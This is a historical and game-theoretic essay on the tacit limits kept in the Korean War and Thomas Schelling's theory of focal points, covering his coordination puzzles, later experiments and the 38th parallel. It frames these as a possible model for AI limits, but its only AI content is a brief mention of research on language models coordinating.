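# The limits kept in the Korean War: how convention draws a line, and whether AI limits could be drawn the same way

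## The Korean War and what each side held back

The Korean War began on 25 June 1950, when North Korea invaded South Korea, and stopped with an armistice on 27 July 1953. Americans and Chinese fought each other on the ground for most of that time, and the Soviet Union armed the northern side. Each side held back from using some weapons or attacking some targets. The United States dropped no nuclear bombs and did not bomb China or the Soviet Union. Its enemies left alone American ships at sea, American bases in Japan and the vital southern port of Pusan. No treaty required these limits. The American economist Thomas Schelling later argued that such limits hold because both sides can see the same conspicuous stopping place and each expects the other to stop there. If he was right about Korea, rival governments might be able to set limits on artificial intelligence the same way, without first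 trusting each other or signing anything.

In a limited war, the parties deliberately refrain from using some weapons or attacking some targets or territory, although they could. A country with no bombers, for example, is not holding its bombers back. Taewoo Kim (2012), in *Limited War, Unlimited Targets*, defines a limited war more loosely as a conflict in which the belligerents do not expend all their resources, which would include nearly every war. A tacit limit is a restraint that both sides keep without a negotiated agreement. A sanctuary is an area that one side operates from and the other does not attack. The best-known sanctuary of the war was Manchuria, the part of China across the Yalu River from North Korea, but the American bases in Japan were also one.

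### Three years of war

Japan ruled Korea as a colony from 1910 until its defeat in 1945. The United States and the Soviet Union then divided the peninsula at the 38th parallel, and by 1948 each half had its own government, communist under Kim Il Sung in the north and anti-communist under Syngman Rhee in the south. Both men claimed the whole of Korea. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, estimates that fighting between the two sides killed over 100,000 people before June 1950. The Soviet and American armies had withdrawn by 1949. Ellis (2026), in *The United States and the Causes of War*, points out that American officials withheld tanks and heavy artillery from Rhee, partly because they feared he would use them to invade the north. Stalin armed Kim, and in April 1950 he approved the invasion of the south after concluding that the United States would not intervene.

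He was wrong about that. The northern army attacked at four in the morning behind Soviet-made tanks and took Seoul, the southern capital, in three days. The Soviet delegate was boycotting the UN Security Council because it still seated the defeated Chinese Nationalists in place of the new communist government, so he was not there to veto the resolutions that called on members to help the South. President Harry Truman sent aircraft and ships within days, and ground troops on 30 June. A UN force under an American general, Douglas MacArthur, fought alongside the South Koreans. Other countries contributed troops, but the United States supplied more than nine-tenths of the UN's air power.

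By August the defenders held only a corner of the peninsula around Pusan. On 15 September MacArthur landed an army far behind the front at Inchon, near Seoul, and the northern forces retreated in disorder. UN troops soon cleared the South, which was all the Security Council had asked of them. Truman then ordered MacArthur to cross the parallel and unify the country.

The Chinese government had warned publicly against this. Between 14 October and 1 November some 80,000 Chinese soldiers crossed the Yalu without the Americans noticing, according to Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a chapter of the US Army's official history. China called them volunteers, which avoided a formal war with the United States. At the end of November they attacked in force and drove the UN army back down the peninsula. In his *Address to Congress*, MacArthur (1951) said that China's entry "created a new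 war". Seoul fell again in January 1951, UN forces recovered it in March, and by the summer the front had settled close to where the war had started. Armistice talks opened in July 1951 and took two years, while the fighting went on. The main dispute was over the return of prisoners. The armistice left Korea divided near the old line, and the two sides have never signed a peace treaty.

The Soviet Union's role is the hardest to classify. Stalin ordered Soviet ships to stay clear of the war zone, did nothing to rescue the North when its army collapsed, and refused to give the Chinese air cover when they crossed the Yalu. But from 1951 he sent pilots, in great secrecy.

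### What stayed out of the war

The main restraints, and how far anyone made them public, were these:

| What stayed out of the war | Who held back | Did anyone announce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | United States | No. Slantchev has President-elect Eisenhower threatening in December 1952 to use them |
| Targets across the Yalu, in Manchuria and the rest of China | United States | In part. Secret orders from 1950; Truman gave the reasons in public in April 1951 |
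| Soviet territory | United States | Secret orders |
| American ships at sea (shore batteries did fire on them) | China, North Korea, Soviet Union | No known declaration |
| American bases in Japan | China, North Korea, Soviet Union | No known declaration |
| Pusan and the rest of the South, from the air | China, North Korea, Soviet Union | No known declaration |

The American limits are easier to document because they were orders. When American leaders extended the air war into North Korea on 29 June 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson insisted that aircraft not cross the Korean border. On 3 July George Stratemeyer, who commanded the American air forces in the Far East, gave his units that order, and Taewoo Kim finds that it stood unchanged until the cease-fire. A year later the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent a secret directive, since published by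 the State Department, to General Matthew Ridgway, who had replaced MacArthur. It barred him from air or naval action against Manchuria, other Chinese territory or Soviet territory unless they approved, and required his forces to stay twelve miles off the Soviet Union.

The officers who wrote such orders worried about how the enemy would interpret an attack. In November 1950 MacArthur wanted to destroy the Yalu bridges to protect his troops. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1950) agreed that this would help him, but feared that the Chinese, and even the Soviets, would react to "what they might well construe as an attack on Manchuria", and that the war would spread.

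The public heard much less, and heard it later. MacArthur had pressed for bombing China and blockading its coast, and had publicly disagreed with the government. On 11 April 1951 Truman dismissed him and went on the radio to explain the policy. In his *Radio Address on Korea*, Truman (1951) said that bombing Manchuria and China would entangle the country in a vast conflict on the Asian mainland, when the purpose of fighting in Korea was to prevent a third world war. He called what the United States was doing a "limited war". Two weeks later a reporter asked about reports that Ridgway now had permission to bomb in Manchuria if necessary, and Truman declined to comment (Truman Library, 1951). A Chinese commander following the American press that month would have learned why the bombers stayed south of the Yalu, but would have had no assurance that they would stay there.

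In private, American commanders gave some limits more weight than others. In September 1952, with the armistice talks stuck, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1952) told their commanders in the region that they might eventually recommend lifting all restrictions, including those on attacking China, with two exceptions. They would still rule out attacks on the Soviet Union itself and any use of atomic or chemical weapons beyond what the government had already authorised.

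The evidence for the other side's restraints is what it did. The list of them comes from Schelling's *Arms and Influence* (1966), which the Isegoria blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) excerpts at length, and Schelling cites no statement from Beijing, Pyongyang or Moscow for any item on it. His claim that the enemy did not "bomb anything in South Korea" also seems too strong. Korean War Online's *The Communist Challenge* records that North Korean planes supported the invading columns, and on 29 June MacArthur watched American and North Korean fighters in combat near Suwon, south of Seoul.

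After that the North had little air power left to withhold. It began the war with 226 aircraft, and a US Air Force study concluded that American attacks had made its air units nearly impotent within a month. So for the rest of 1950, Pusan was probably safe from air attack more because the North was weak than because it held back. The case for a deliberate limit is stronger from 1951, once Soviet pilots had joined in. Even then, conduct alone can't show whether Chinese and Soviet leaders chose to spare the port or doubted that their planes would get through.

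### The war inside the limits

Despite these limits, the fighting was intense. Schelling compared its density of fire and manpower with that of the campaigns of the two world wars, and wrote that within the limits the war was "all out". North Korea's towns suffered the most.

Besides banning bombers from the border areas, Washington at first allowed them to hit only military targets. When Emmett O'Donnell, who led the heavy bombers, asked to "do a fire job" on five industrial cities, MacArthur refused and cited his instructions. Taewoo Kim shows that the military-targets rule protected civilians less than the Air Force claimed. In July 1950 the Air Force's own analysts calculated that a single bomb had a 0.7 percent chance of hitting a target 20 feet by 500, so a B-29 needed 209 bombs for an 80 percent chance of hitting it. The targets were mostly railway yards and factories in crowded towns,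 and the bombs that missed fell nearby. The South Korean government counted 4,250 people killed by American bombing in Seoul, an allied city, between June and September.

After China entered the war, the rule of bombing only military targets broke down. On 5 November 1950 MacArthur declared that every "installation, facility, and village in North Korea" was now a military target, apart from some hydroelectric plants. That day 22 B-29s dropped incendiary bombs on Kanggye, a town near the Chinese border, and the Air Force later estimated that 75 percent of it was destroyed. Stratemeyer told his fighter-bomber commander to destroy any building that could give shelter. Kim concludes from mission reports that pilots who found no troops attacked whatever village was in their area. Washington never changed its official policy of hitting only military targets, but nobody there stopped MacArthur.

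By the armistice, 18 of North Korea's 22 main cities were at least half destroyed, according to American damage assessments. Pyongyang had lost 75 percent of its area, Hwangju 97 percent and Sinanju all of it. In May 1953, just after the rice was planted and weeks before the armistice, American aircraft broke irrigation dams north of Pyongyang. Water from the Toksan dam destroyed 700 buildings in the city and ruined thousands of acres of rice. Over the whole war, the United States dropped about 635,000 tons of bombs on Korea, plus about 32,000 tons of napalm, compared with about 503,000 tons of bombs in the entire Pacific theatre of the Second World War.

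Kim thinks that these attacks "put the term 'limited war' to shame". He has a point, since the word "limited" can suggest something mild. But the term is defined by what the parties held back, and governments can hold back a great deal and still burn most of the cities in the country where they are fighting.

Estimates of the dead differ widely. About a million soldiers died on all sides. The United States lost some 36,500 dead or missing and South Korea over 160,000, while estimates of China's dead run from 183,000 to 198,000. The US Defense Department puts North Korea's military dead at about 215,000, and the highest estimate is around 317,000. Estimates of civilian deaths run from 1.5 million to 3 million, a range wider than the total number of soldiers killed. South Korea's defence ministry counted about 374,000 civilian deaths in the South, but for the North it gave only a combined figure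 of 1.5 million killed, injured and missing. There is no agreed number of deaths from the bombing. The Soviet ambassador in Pyongyang, who was also the North's chief military adviser, estimated 282,000.

### The limits that did not last

The limits in the table lasted to the end of the war, but several other American rules did not. The ban on burning cities held for about four months. On 24 October 1950 MacArthur lifted a limit on how close his non-Korean troops could go to the Chinese and Soviet borders, according to Korean War Online's *Signs of Victory*. Ridgway's 1951 directive listed the power plants on the Yalu, along with Manchuria, as off limits without special approval. In June 1952 UN aircraft bombed five North Korean power plants, including the big one at Sui-ho on the Yalu, according to the State Department. The Joint Chiefs had also told MacArthur to stop attacking Rashin, a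 port close to the Soviet Union, but in August 1951 they asked for permission to lift that ban, other State Department records show.

Some of these rules were meant to spare civilians, and others to avoid provoking China or the Soviet Union, which was also the reason for not crossing the Yalu. By 1953 American pilots could burn almost any town in North Korea, but they still had orders not to attack airfields across the river. Why did the limits on crossing the Yalu and using the atomic bomb hold when so many others gave way?

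## What a focal point is and how it can settle a limit

Schelling's answer begins with a man and his wife who lose each other in a department store without having agreed where to meet. He can't simply go where he thinks she will go, because she is trying to go where she thinks he will. But if one place in the store is so obvious that each is sure the other will think of it, they will probably meet there. Schelling thought that enemies at war could settle on a place to stop in much the same way. He published the argument in *Bargaining, communication, and limited war* (1957), less than four years after the armistice, and it became the third chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

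### Matching without talking

Armies that find a stopping place this way are engaged in tacit bargaining. They reach an understanding through their actions, with little or no direct communication. It is bargaining because the two sides want different things. The couple in the store don't much care where they meet, but an army that stops at a river usually gives something up.

When people need to make the same choice, a focal point is an option that each picks because they expect the others to pick it. An option usually becomes a focal point because it is salient, meaning that it stands out from the alternatives, but the most salient option is not always the focal point. Schelling showed people maps and asked them to imagine that they had parachuted into the area and had to find a partner they couldn't talk to. Most people went to the house when the map had one house and many crossroads, and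 to the crossroads when it had one crossroads and many houses. Houses may stand out more than crossroads, but if there are three houses and nothing to tell them apart, two people who each go to a house have only a one-in-three chance of meeting.

Salience also depends on who is looking. Schelling thought that ordinary people lost on a circular plain would go to the centre to meet, but that only people who knew some mathematics would expect to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregularly shaped one.

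A fact is common knowledge between two people if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Suppose the husband and wife have each read a notice telling separated shoppers to go to the information booth, but neither knows that the other has read it. Both know the rule, but it is not common knowledge, so each has reason to doubt that the other will follow it. A large sign removes that reason for doubt if everyone can see it and can see that everyone else sees it. In Korea, the fact that the Yalu was the border could be common knowledge between the two sides, but the American order of July 1950 not to cross the river could not, because it was secret.

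The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work in his 1969 book *Convention*. For Lewis, a regularity in a group's behavior is a convention if members conform to it, expect one another to conform, and prefer to conform as long as the others do, although another regularity would have served as well. All of this must be common knowledge among them. Driving on the right is the usual example. In *How inductive inferences can be grounded on salience alone*, Sugden traces much of the idea to David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* of 1739–40, in which two men rowing a boat keep time with each other without having promised anything.

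So a focal point can work the first time, between strangers, while a convention needs a pattern of behaviour that people have already seen. If people repeat a choice that began as a focal point, it can become a convention, and this is how precedent sets a limit over time.

### Schelling's puzzles

Schelling tried his idea on a few dozen people in New Haven, Connecticut, a sample he admitted was unscientific. He gave them puzzles in which they won only if their answers fitted an unseen partner's. In some puzzles the partners had the same interests, and in others they wanted different answers. The table gives some of his counts. The last two columns, calculated from these counts, show the chance that players drawn at random from his sample would match and the chance if everyone had chosen blindly.

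| Puzzle | Most common answer | Chance of a match | Chance if all chose blindly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name heads or tails | Heads: 36 of 42 | 75% | 50% |
| Tick one square in a four-by-four grid | Top left: 24 of 41 | At least 34% | 6% |
| Divide $100 into two piles, as your partner does | Fifty-fifty: 36 of 41 | At least 77% | 1% (whole dollars) |
| Name heads or tails; on heads one player gets $3 and the other $2, on tails the reverse | Heads: 31 of 44 | 58% | 50% |
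| Three players, each owning one of the letters A, B and C, list the letters in order; the owner of the first letter gets the most | ABC: 33 of 40 | At least 55% | 3% |

People were often very good at this. When asked where and when they would meet someone in New York if they couldn't arrange it beforehand, a majority chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. They did worse when two answers stood out about equally. Given a choice of six numbers, they split mainly between 7 and 100, with 7 slightly ahead.

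When players wanted different answers, many accepted the worse prize because they thought their partner would expect them to. In the last puzzle, the player who owned the letter C earned least from the order ABC, yet 14 of the 16 people given that letter wrote ABC. In another puzzle, two players each claimed a share of $100 and got nothing if their claims added up to more than $100. Of 40 people, 36 claimed exactly $50, and two more claimed $49 and $49.99, so at least nine in ten pairs would have been paid.

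Schelling's figures also give a reason for caution that he didn't discuss, because having a conspicuous answer did nothing for the disadvantaged side in his heads-or-tails game with unequal prizes. Two players picked at random would have matched 75 percent of the time when the prizes were equal, but only 58 percent when they were unequal, a little better than tossing a coin. Players whose larger prize was on heads would have earned $1.66 on average. Those whose larger prize was on tails would have earned $1.25, exactly what they could expect if everyone had chosen at random. The samples were small, and chance may account for part of the drop in matches.

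The clue that settles a puzzle can come from outside, and it need not be fair. In one puzzle, a man has lost $16, and he and the finder must each write down a claim without consulting the other. A mediator suggests $11 for the owner and $5 for the finder. All 15 people who played accepted the suggestion. In another puzzle, two people with incomes of $100 and $150 had to share a tax of $25. Most split it in proportion to income, $10 and $15. When Schelling added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an equal split instead, because the extra information obscured the income figures that had made the proportional answer obvious.

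A single player can supply the clue. Schelling had players choose one of five letters, and told them that one partner had proposed the letter R before the organiser cut off communication. Most players on both sides then chose R, since nobody had proposed anything else. If war works the same way, a government can help settle a limit just by announcing where it will stop, even if the enemy never replies.

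### Two commanders and a river

The map problem comes closest to Korea. Two commanders face each other on a map with roads, houses and a river. Each wants as much land as possible without a fight. Without talking, each must draw the line that his troops will occupy. The troops fight if the lines overlap, and Schelling assumes that they also fight if the lines leave much empty ground between them. The commanders avoid a fight only if they draw the same line, or very nearly the same one.

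Of the 22 people who commanded one side, 14 drew the line exactly along the river. The count for the other side is uncertain. If it were 14 out of 23, nine people would have avoided the river, but Schelling counts seven, which would fit either 14 out of 21 or 16 out of 23. A random pair of commanders would draw matching lines about 43 percent of the time with the first of those counts and about 44 percent with the second.

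The 15 people who ignored the river show what would have happened without it. They drew 14 different lines, and only one of the 56 possible pairs among them matched, a success rate of just under 2 percent. The river therefore made a match more than twenty times as likely. Roads would have let a commander choose a fairer division, but the map had several roads and only one river, so a commander who chose a road still had to guess which one the other would choose.

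Although two-thirds of the people in Schelling's sample chose the river, a random pair would still have ended up fighting more often than not, because both commanders have to choose it and two-thirds of two-thirds is less than half. For nine pairs in ten to avoid a fight, about 95 percent of the people on each side would have to pick the river. Coordinating is easier in a war in one respect, since armies that stop in different places can watch each other and adjust, while Schelling's commanders had only one try.

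Schelling thought that the river would matter even if the commanders could talk. People who bargain openly still have to decide when to stop making concessions, and each will hold out if he expects the other to give more ground. Someone who has demanded 60 percent can come down to 50 and stop there, because an equal split is a recognisable stopping place. If he comes down to 49, the other side will expect him to keep conceding. An army that has retreated to a river can make a stand there for the same reason. If it gives up the river and has no other obvious place to stop, the enemy can't tell where it will stop next.

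Schelling saw the same pull in real negotiations. The governments that set up UNRRA, the relief agency of the 1940s, considered many formulas for sharing its costs and settled on 1 percent of each country's gross national product. The United States also preferred that formula, which fits his view that much of the skill in bargaining lies in making one's favoured outcome the obvious one.

### Choosing a limit and keeping it

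A small game with invented numbers separates the question of why two sides settle on one limit rather than another from the question of why they don't break it afterwards. Two armies, Blue and Red, can each stop at a river or at a ridge. Both would rather share either limit than have none, but Blue does better if both stop at the river, and Red if both stop at the ridge.

| | Red stops at the river | Red stops at the ridge |
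|---|---|---|
| **Blue stops at the river** | Blue 3, Red 2 | Blue 0, Red 0 |
| **Blue stops at the ridge** | Blue 0, Red 0 | Blue 2, Red 3 |

These are the payoffs from Schelling's second heads-or-tails puzzle. Game theorists call this kind of game the Battle of the Sexes, and Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2019) treat it as the simplest form of tacit bargaining.

If both armies stop at the river, neither gains by moving to the ridge alone, because it would get 0. The same is true if both stop at the ridge. So the payoffs alone do not determine which limit the armies will share. Each army's best choice depends on where it expects the other to stop. Suppose Red thinks Blue will stop at the river with probability *p*. Red expects 2*p* from the river and 3(1 − *p*) from the ridge, so the river is better for Red only if *p* is more than 3/5. The river is better for Blue if it thinks the probability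 that Red will stop there is more than 2/5.

Salience can raise Red's estimate of the chance that Blue will go to the river above 60 percent. If the river is the one feature that both armies notice, and each knows that the other notices it, Red can expect Blue there and will go there too, although it would prefer the ridge. Without such a feature, the armies might choose at random. If they do so with odds that neither can improve on by changing its own, they match 48 percent of the time and earn 1.2 each on average. Red would do better if both went to the river every time.

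Suppose that both armies have stopped at the river and the war continues in rounds. After each round there is a two-in-three chance of another, so the war lasts three rounds on average, counting the current one. Either side can cross the river by surprise and earn 5 in that round. After that there are no limits left, and both sides earn 0 in every later round. Red can expect 3 × 2 = 6 if it stays and 5 if it crosses, so it stays. Blue has a stronger reason to stay, since it can expect 9 from staying and 5 from crossing. If the chance of another round were only one in two, Red could expect 4 from staying and would cross.

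Red stays behind the river here because crossing it could mean losing the limit. If the armies had settled on the ridge instead, Blue would stay behind it for the same reason, and the calculation would be the same with the names swapped. So fear of losing all limits can explain why the armies keep whichever line they have, but not why they have that one. The river's salience explains why they chose it, but doesn't reduce the 5 that Red could gain by crossing.

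Schelling suggested that enemies may respect a rule because, once they have broken it, they can't be sure of finding another in time to stop the war from widening. In the game, let *r* be the chance that after a Red crossing both armies settle at the ridge, where Red earns 3 a round. With an average of two rounds left after the crossing, crossing is worth 5 + 6*r* to Red, which is more than the 6 it earns by not crossing if *r* is above one in six. Red therefore has a reason to break the first line if a second obvious line lies nearby, especially one that Red prefers.

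A worse war weakens that reason. If each side loses 5 a round in a war without limits, instead of earning nothing, crossing is worth 16*r* − 5 to Red. Red then stays unless it thinks the chance of finding a new limit is above 11/16, or about 69 percent. All these sums assume that Blue notices the crossing. If Red could cross in secret, it might earn the 5 and keep the limit.

### Why "no gas" and not "some gas"

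Schelling's wartime cases were Korea and poison gas. The main powers had used gas heavily in the First World War and had stocks of it in the Second, but they did not use it against each other on the battlefields of Europe. Schelling called this agreement largely tacit. It had antecedents, as he acknowledged, and the most important was the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibited using gas in war. But the protocol did not enforce itself, and enemies who were breaking other treaties kept to this rule without negotiating about it.

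Schelling doubted that they could have reached any other agreement on gas without talking. Armies could have used gas only against soldiers, or only in defence, or only after a warning, or only from certain kinds of shell or vehicle. Some of those rules would have made military sense, and some might have favoured neither side. But there were many of them, and an army that wanted to follow one could not have known which its enemy had in mind. "No gas" stood out from these rules as the river stood out from the roads on the commanders' map.

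The partial rules have a further weakness: the enemy could misread them. If one army uses gas in defence, the other may conclude either that its enemy is following a rule about defence or that it has dropped all rules. Under a complete ban, a single gas attack can only mean that the ban has been broken. Schelling made the same case against a rule allowing "some" nuclear weapons in Korea.

The rule against gas did not always hold, however. Japan used gas for years against Chinese forces, who had little ability to reply in kind. Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers while its army refrained from using gas in battle. The rule held mainly between armies that could each have gassed the other, and fear of retaliation explains that pattern better than the rule's simplicity does. But its simplicity helps explain why those armies didn't try to negotiate some lesser use of gas.

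Schelling wrote that the limits in Korea and the absence of gas were more persuasive evidence that limited war was likely than everything else in his discussion. He did not think his puzzles showed this. He claimed instead that the theory shows people where to look for the terms of an agreement. They should expect terms that differ in kind from the alternatives, and be ready to accept unfair or inconvenient terms if those are the only ones both sides can recognise.

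### What later experiments found

Economists have since repeated Schelling's puzzles under better controls. In *The Nature of Salience*, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994) put the same questions to two groups. One group could answer however they liked, and the other had to match an unseen partner. The second group's answers bunched together much more. People could match by accident if most of them thought of the same answer first, but the difference between the groups showed that people change their answers when they need to match.

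That result led to a distinction between kinds of salience that researchers still use. An answer has primary salience for someone if it comes to mind first, and secondary salience if that person thinks it will come to the other player's mind first. It has Schelling salience if it would look like the obvious solution to anyone trying to coordinate. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives the example of the Eiffel Tower, which has Schelling salience as a place to meet in Paris. Someone may think first of a favourite café and still go to the tower.

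But enemies in a war never have identical interests, and the evidence is much less favorable to Schelling when interests conflict. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) compared games with equal prizes to games in which each player earned slightly more from a different choice. In one game, people imagined that they and a University of Chicago student each had to pick one of two Chicago skyscrapers, one far more famous than the other. When the prizes were equal, players usually coordinated on the conspicuous choice. When the prizes differed even minutely, the choices' labels had much less effect and players often failed to match.

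The result is surprising because a tiny difference should hardly matter to a careful player. Suppose that the famous tower pays one player $101 and the other $100, and that the second tower pays them the reverse. By the arithmetic of the Blue and Red game, the player who gets $100 at the famous tower should still go there if he thinks the chance of finding his partner there is even slightly above 50 percent. Crawford and colleagues suspect that people don't reason this way. They prefer "level-k" explanations, in which each player assumes that the other reasons one step less than he does. A player who expects his partner to go where the partner's prize is bigger may go there too, and if the partner has the same thought about him, they miss each other.

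This weakens a natural defence of Schelling, which is that real wars are so terrible that small differences between two limits won't matter. Lowering the payoff for failure in the Blue and Red game from 0 to −5 reduces the confidence Red needs only from 60 percent to 53. The players in the skyscraper game needed hardly more than 50 percent and still had trouble coordinating. Experimenters have found that higher stakes make focal points stronger, but in games where the players have no conflict over where to meet.

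Keeping players ignorant of their differences also doesn't seem to help much. Isoni and colleagues varied how much players knew about each other's payoffs, and this mostly made no difference to how well they coordinated. Reminding players of what they have in common works somewhat better, though their conflicting interests still make coordination harder.

But in Schelling's conflict puzzles, players did poorly when they had two labels and unequal prizes, and far better than chance when they had to pick one order of three letters or one line across a map. One possible reason is the number of alternatives. A player who rejects heads can only choose tails, which his partner may well have chosen too, but a commander who rejects the river has countless other lines to choose from and almost no chance of picking the same one as his enemy. If so, focal points should be most reliable where one option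 stands out among many, and least reliable where two options stand out and each side prefers a different one. That would fit both sets of results, although the skyscraper experiments were not designed to test it.

The remaining problem is whether the two sides see the same thing. Schelling suspected that so many of his subjects chose to meet at Grand Central partly because they lived around New Haven. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), a paper on whether AI systems that produce text can match one another's choices, treats this problem mathematically. If two players rank the options by salience in the same way, a little random variation to break ties is enough to give them a single focal point. If they rank the options differently, in general no single focal point exists. The most useful exception is when the players agree only on which option stands out most. An American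 general and a Chinese general in 1950 had much less in common than two people from New Haven, so a tacit limit between them would probably have had to rest on an exception of that kind, some feature that each could see on his own map.

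## River, border and parallel: what the Korean lines rested on

American and Chinese generals could find the Yalu and the 38th parallel equally easily on their maps. Yet armies crossed the parallel repeatedly in the first year of the war, while the United States never sent troops or bombers across the Yalu. So being conspicuous can't be enough for a line to make armies stop.

A line can rest on a physical mark, such as a river or a coast, on legal status, such as a border both governments have accepted, or on mutual recognition. Mutual recognition means that each side expects the other to treat the line as a limit and knows that the other expects the same of it. This takes more than knowing where the line is. Everyone in Korea knew where the parallel ran, but for most of the war nobody could count on a winning army to stop there.

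### How the parallel became a line

The 38th parallel cuts across Korea's ridges, roads and rivers without following any of them. According to an official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Schnabel and Watson, 1998), American officers chose it on the night of 10 to 11 August 1945. Japan had just offered to surrender, and the Allies had to settle which army would disarm the Japanese troops in each place. Colonel C. H. Bonesteel of the War Department, who drafted the order, wanted to keep as much of Korea as possible out of Soviet hands, although Soviet troops were within easy reach and the Americans were hundreds of miles away. The parallel put Seoul, its port of Inchon and the southern port of Pusan on the American side.

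The Navy's planner, Rear Admiral M. B. Gardner, preferred the 39th parallel, which would also have given the Americans the Manchurian port of Dairen. The Army's planner answered that the Soviets were unlikely to accept a line so far north, and the State Department backed him. Truman approved the order on 15 August, subject to the agreement of the main allies. The Soviet government asked for some changes, but none concerned Korea. Its troops stopped at the 38th parallel, although the first American occupation troops didn't land until 8 September.

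Bandow (2010) calls the parallel "arbitrarily chosen" in *The Role and Responsibilities of the United States in the Korean War*. It was arbitrary as far as the landscape goes, but the officers had reasons for wanting a line in roughly that place. A few weeks earlier, at the Potsdam conference, American officers had been ready to propose a boundary that kept Seoul and at least one other major port, though discussion never got that far. Schnabel and Watson think this boundary would have fallen very near the parallel. Using a line of latitude at all was arbitrary, but it made the line easy to propose in a hurry. Bonesteel could describe it in a few words, and officers in Moscow could find it without being sent a map. Schelling makes the same point in *Arms and Influence*, excerpted by Isegoria, where he says that lines of latitude are only lines on a map but are "on everybody's map".

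For those four weeks, a Soviet army that could have taken the whole peninsula stayed behind a line that nothing on the ground marked. This is good evidence that a line can hold without a physical mark. It is weaker evidence that a tacit limit can hold, because Washington had proposed this line in writing and Moscow had accepted it.

### Crossing it, and China's warning

The 1945 order decided who would accept a surrender. It didn't make the parallel a border, and each Korean government claimed the land on both sides. The UN General Assembly had called for a unified Korea in 1947, 1948 and 1949. When the UN army reached the parallel at the end of September 1950, it had little legal reason to stop.

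The allied governments still treated the crossing as a serious step. South Korean troops went first, on 30 September. On 5 October the British military chiefs suggested that the other forces wait at the parallel for a week or two and warn the North to surrender or face invasion. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, replied that this was more or less what was happening. George Marshall, the Secretary of Defense, had told MacArthur to "feel unhampered" about going north, but Schnabel and Watson explain that he wanted the crossing made with as little noise and delay as possible. His wish to avoid noise suggests that Washington still thought the line mattered. American patrols crossed on 7 and 8 October, and the main attack began on the 9th.

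China had stated its own limits by then. On 25 September its acting chief of staff told K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador in Beijing, that China would not "sit back with folded hands" while the Americans came up to its border. About a week later Premier Zhou Enlai summoned Panikkar and named the parallel instead. China would enter the war if American troops crossed it, but not if South Korean troops crossed alone. British diplomats passed the warning to Washington, where it arrived early on 3 October, six days before the main attack.

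Few people in Washington believed the message. Truman thought that Panikkar had "played the game of the Chinese Communists fairly regularly" and that the message might be a bluff to influence the coming UN vote on Korea. Acheson saw it as part of a Soviet and Chinese effort to save the North by diplomacy. On 12 October the CIA concluded that China probably would not intervene in 1950 unless the Soviet Union had decided on a global war. Three days later, at a meeting on Wake Island in the Pacific, Truman asked MacArthur about the chances of Chinese or Soviet interference, and MacArthur answered, "Very little." He also said he was puzzled that the Chinese had taken such a risky position. Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu at about that time.

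The Americans received and understood Zhou's message, but they didn't expect China to act on it, so the parallel never became a limit between them. The message was easier to doubt than a proposal in Schelling's puzzle of the letter R, where the only proposal made usually wins. A player has no reason to propose R falsely, since both players lose if they don't match, but a government whose ally is losing ground has good reason to announce a line it doesn't intend to defend.

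Schelling played down the parallel's part in China's decision. In the *Arms and Influence* extracts on Isegoria, he says that China entered mainly to stop the Americans from conquering all of Korea, and that no obvious incident set it off. Zhou's message counts against this, because he had named the incident in advance. The timing fits Schelling's account better. China seems to have agreed in principle to fight on 2 October, a week before the American divisions crossed, if the Soviet Union supplied equipment. Its troops first struck on 25 October, far north of the parallel. Beijing may have cared about the parallel mainly because, once the Americans crossed it, they had no obvious place to stop before the Chinese border.

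### The waist

Korea is about 220 miles across at its widest, according to Schnabel's *Policy and Direction* (1972), but it narrows north of Pyongyang at what soldiers called the waist. Schelling considered the waist the main alternative to the parallel. It offered a shorter line to defend, and he also thought both sides would have understood a halt there. Neither an army advancing to the waist nor one retreating to it would have seemed bound to keep going.

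Washington came close to using it. On 27 September 1950 the Joint Chiefs allowed MacArthur to operate north of the parallel, but told him that, as a matter of policy, only South Korean troops should operate in the province next to the Soviet Union or along the Manchurian border. Under the plan MacArthur issued the next day, his other troops would stop at a line from Chongju, near the west coast, to Hamhung in the east, and the South Koreans would deal with everything beyond it. Zhou had also distinguished American troops from South Korean ones, though he drew his line much farther south.

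The limit lasted less than a month. On 17 October MacArthur moved it about 30 miles north, to within 45 miles of the border in places. Two days later he told his commanders to be ready to advance to the border. On 24 October he let them use any troops they needed to take the whole of North Korea, and urged them forward "with all speed". The Joint Chiefs reminded him of their order and asked for his reasons. He replied that the South Koreans were too weak to do the job alone, that the order had been only "a matter of policy" and open to change, and that Marshall had told him to feel unhampered.

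The Joint Chiefs let MacArthur's decision stand. General J. Lawton Collins, the Army's chief of staff, later cited it as the first time MacArthur had violated one of their directives. By 1 November an American regiment was 18 miles from Sinuiju, a town on the Yalu. Schnabel's book includes a photograph of Thanksgiving services on the river's bank.

Only the Joint Chiefs could have held MacArthur to this limit, because the Chinese did not know about it. The State Department had wanted to tell them something similar. It asked that MacArthur assure the UN Security Council that he would not interfere with the Suiho power plant on the Yalu, which the CIA thought China might send troops to protect. The Joint Chiefs authorised the statement on 21 October, but MacArthur declined to make it. Washington never announced its limit, so China could not rely on it or protest when it moved.

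The waist also had a fault that Schelling didn't mention. It is a region, so several lines could be drawn across it. At Wake Island, MacArthur said he would pull his non-Korean troops back behind a line from 20 miles north of Pyongyang to Hamhung. That line had the same eastern end as his September line but a different western end. If one general could draw the line in two places within three weeks, two enemies might easily have chosen different places. On the commanders' map in Schelling's puzzle, the waist would have been more like the roads than the river.

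Even a perfect line might have failed in those months, because neither side wanted to stop while it was winning. In October the Americans expected to unify the country, and in December the Chinese drove them south past the waist and then past the parallel. When both sides were ready to settle, the front lay well south of the waist, and adopting the waist as the line would have required the Chinese to give up a large piece of the North.

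### The river and half its bridges

Unlike the parallel and the waist, the border with Manchuria followed a large river, the Yalu, which both China and the United States accepted as the edge of Korea. In the extracts on Isegoria, Schelling calls a national boundary marked by a river "doubly distinctive".

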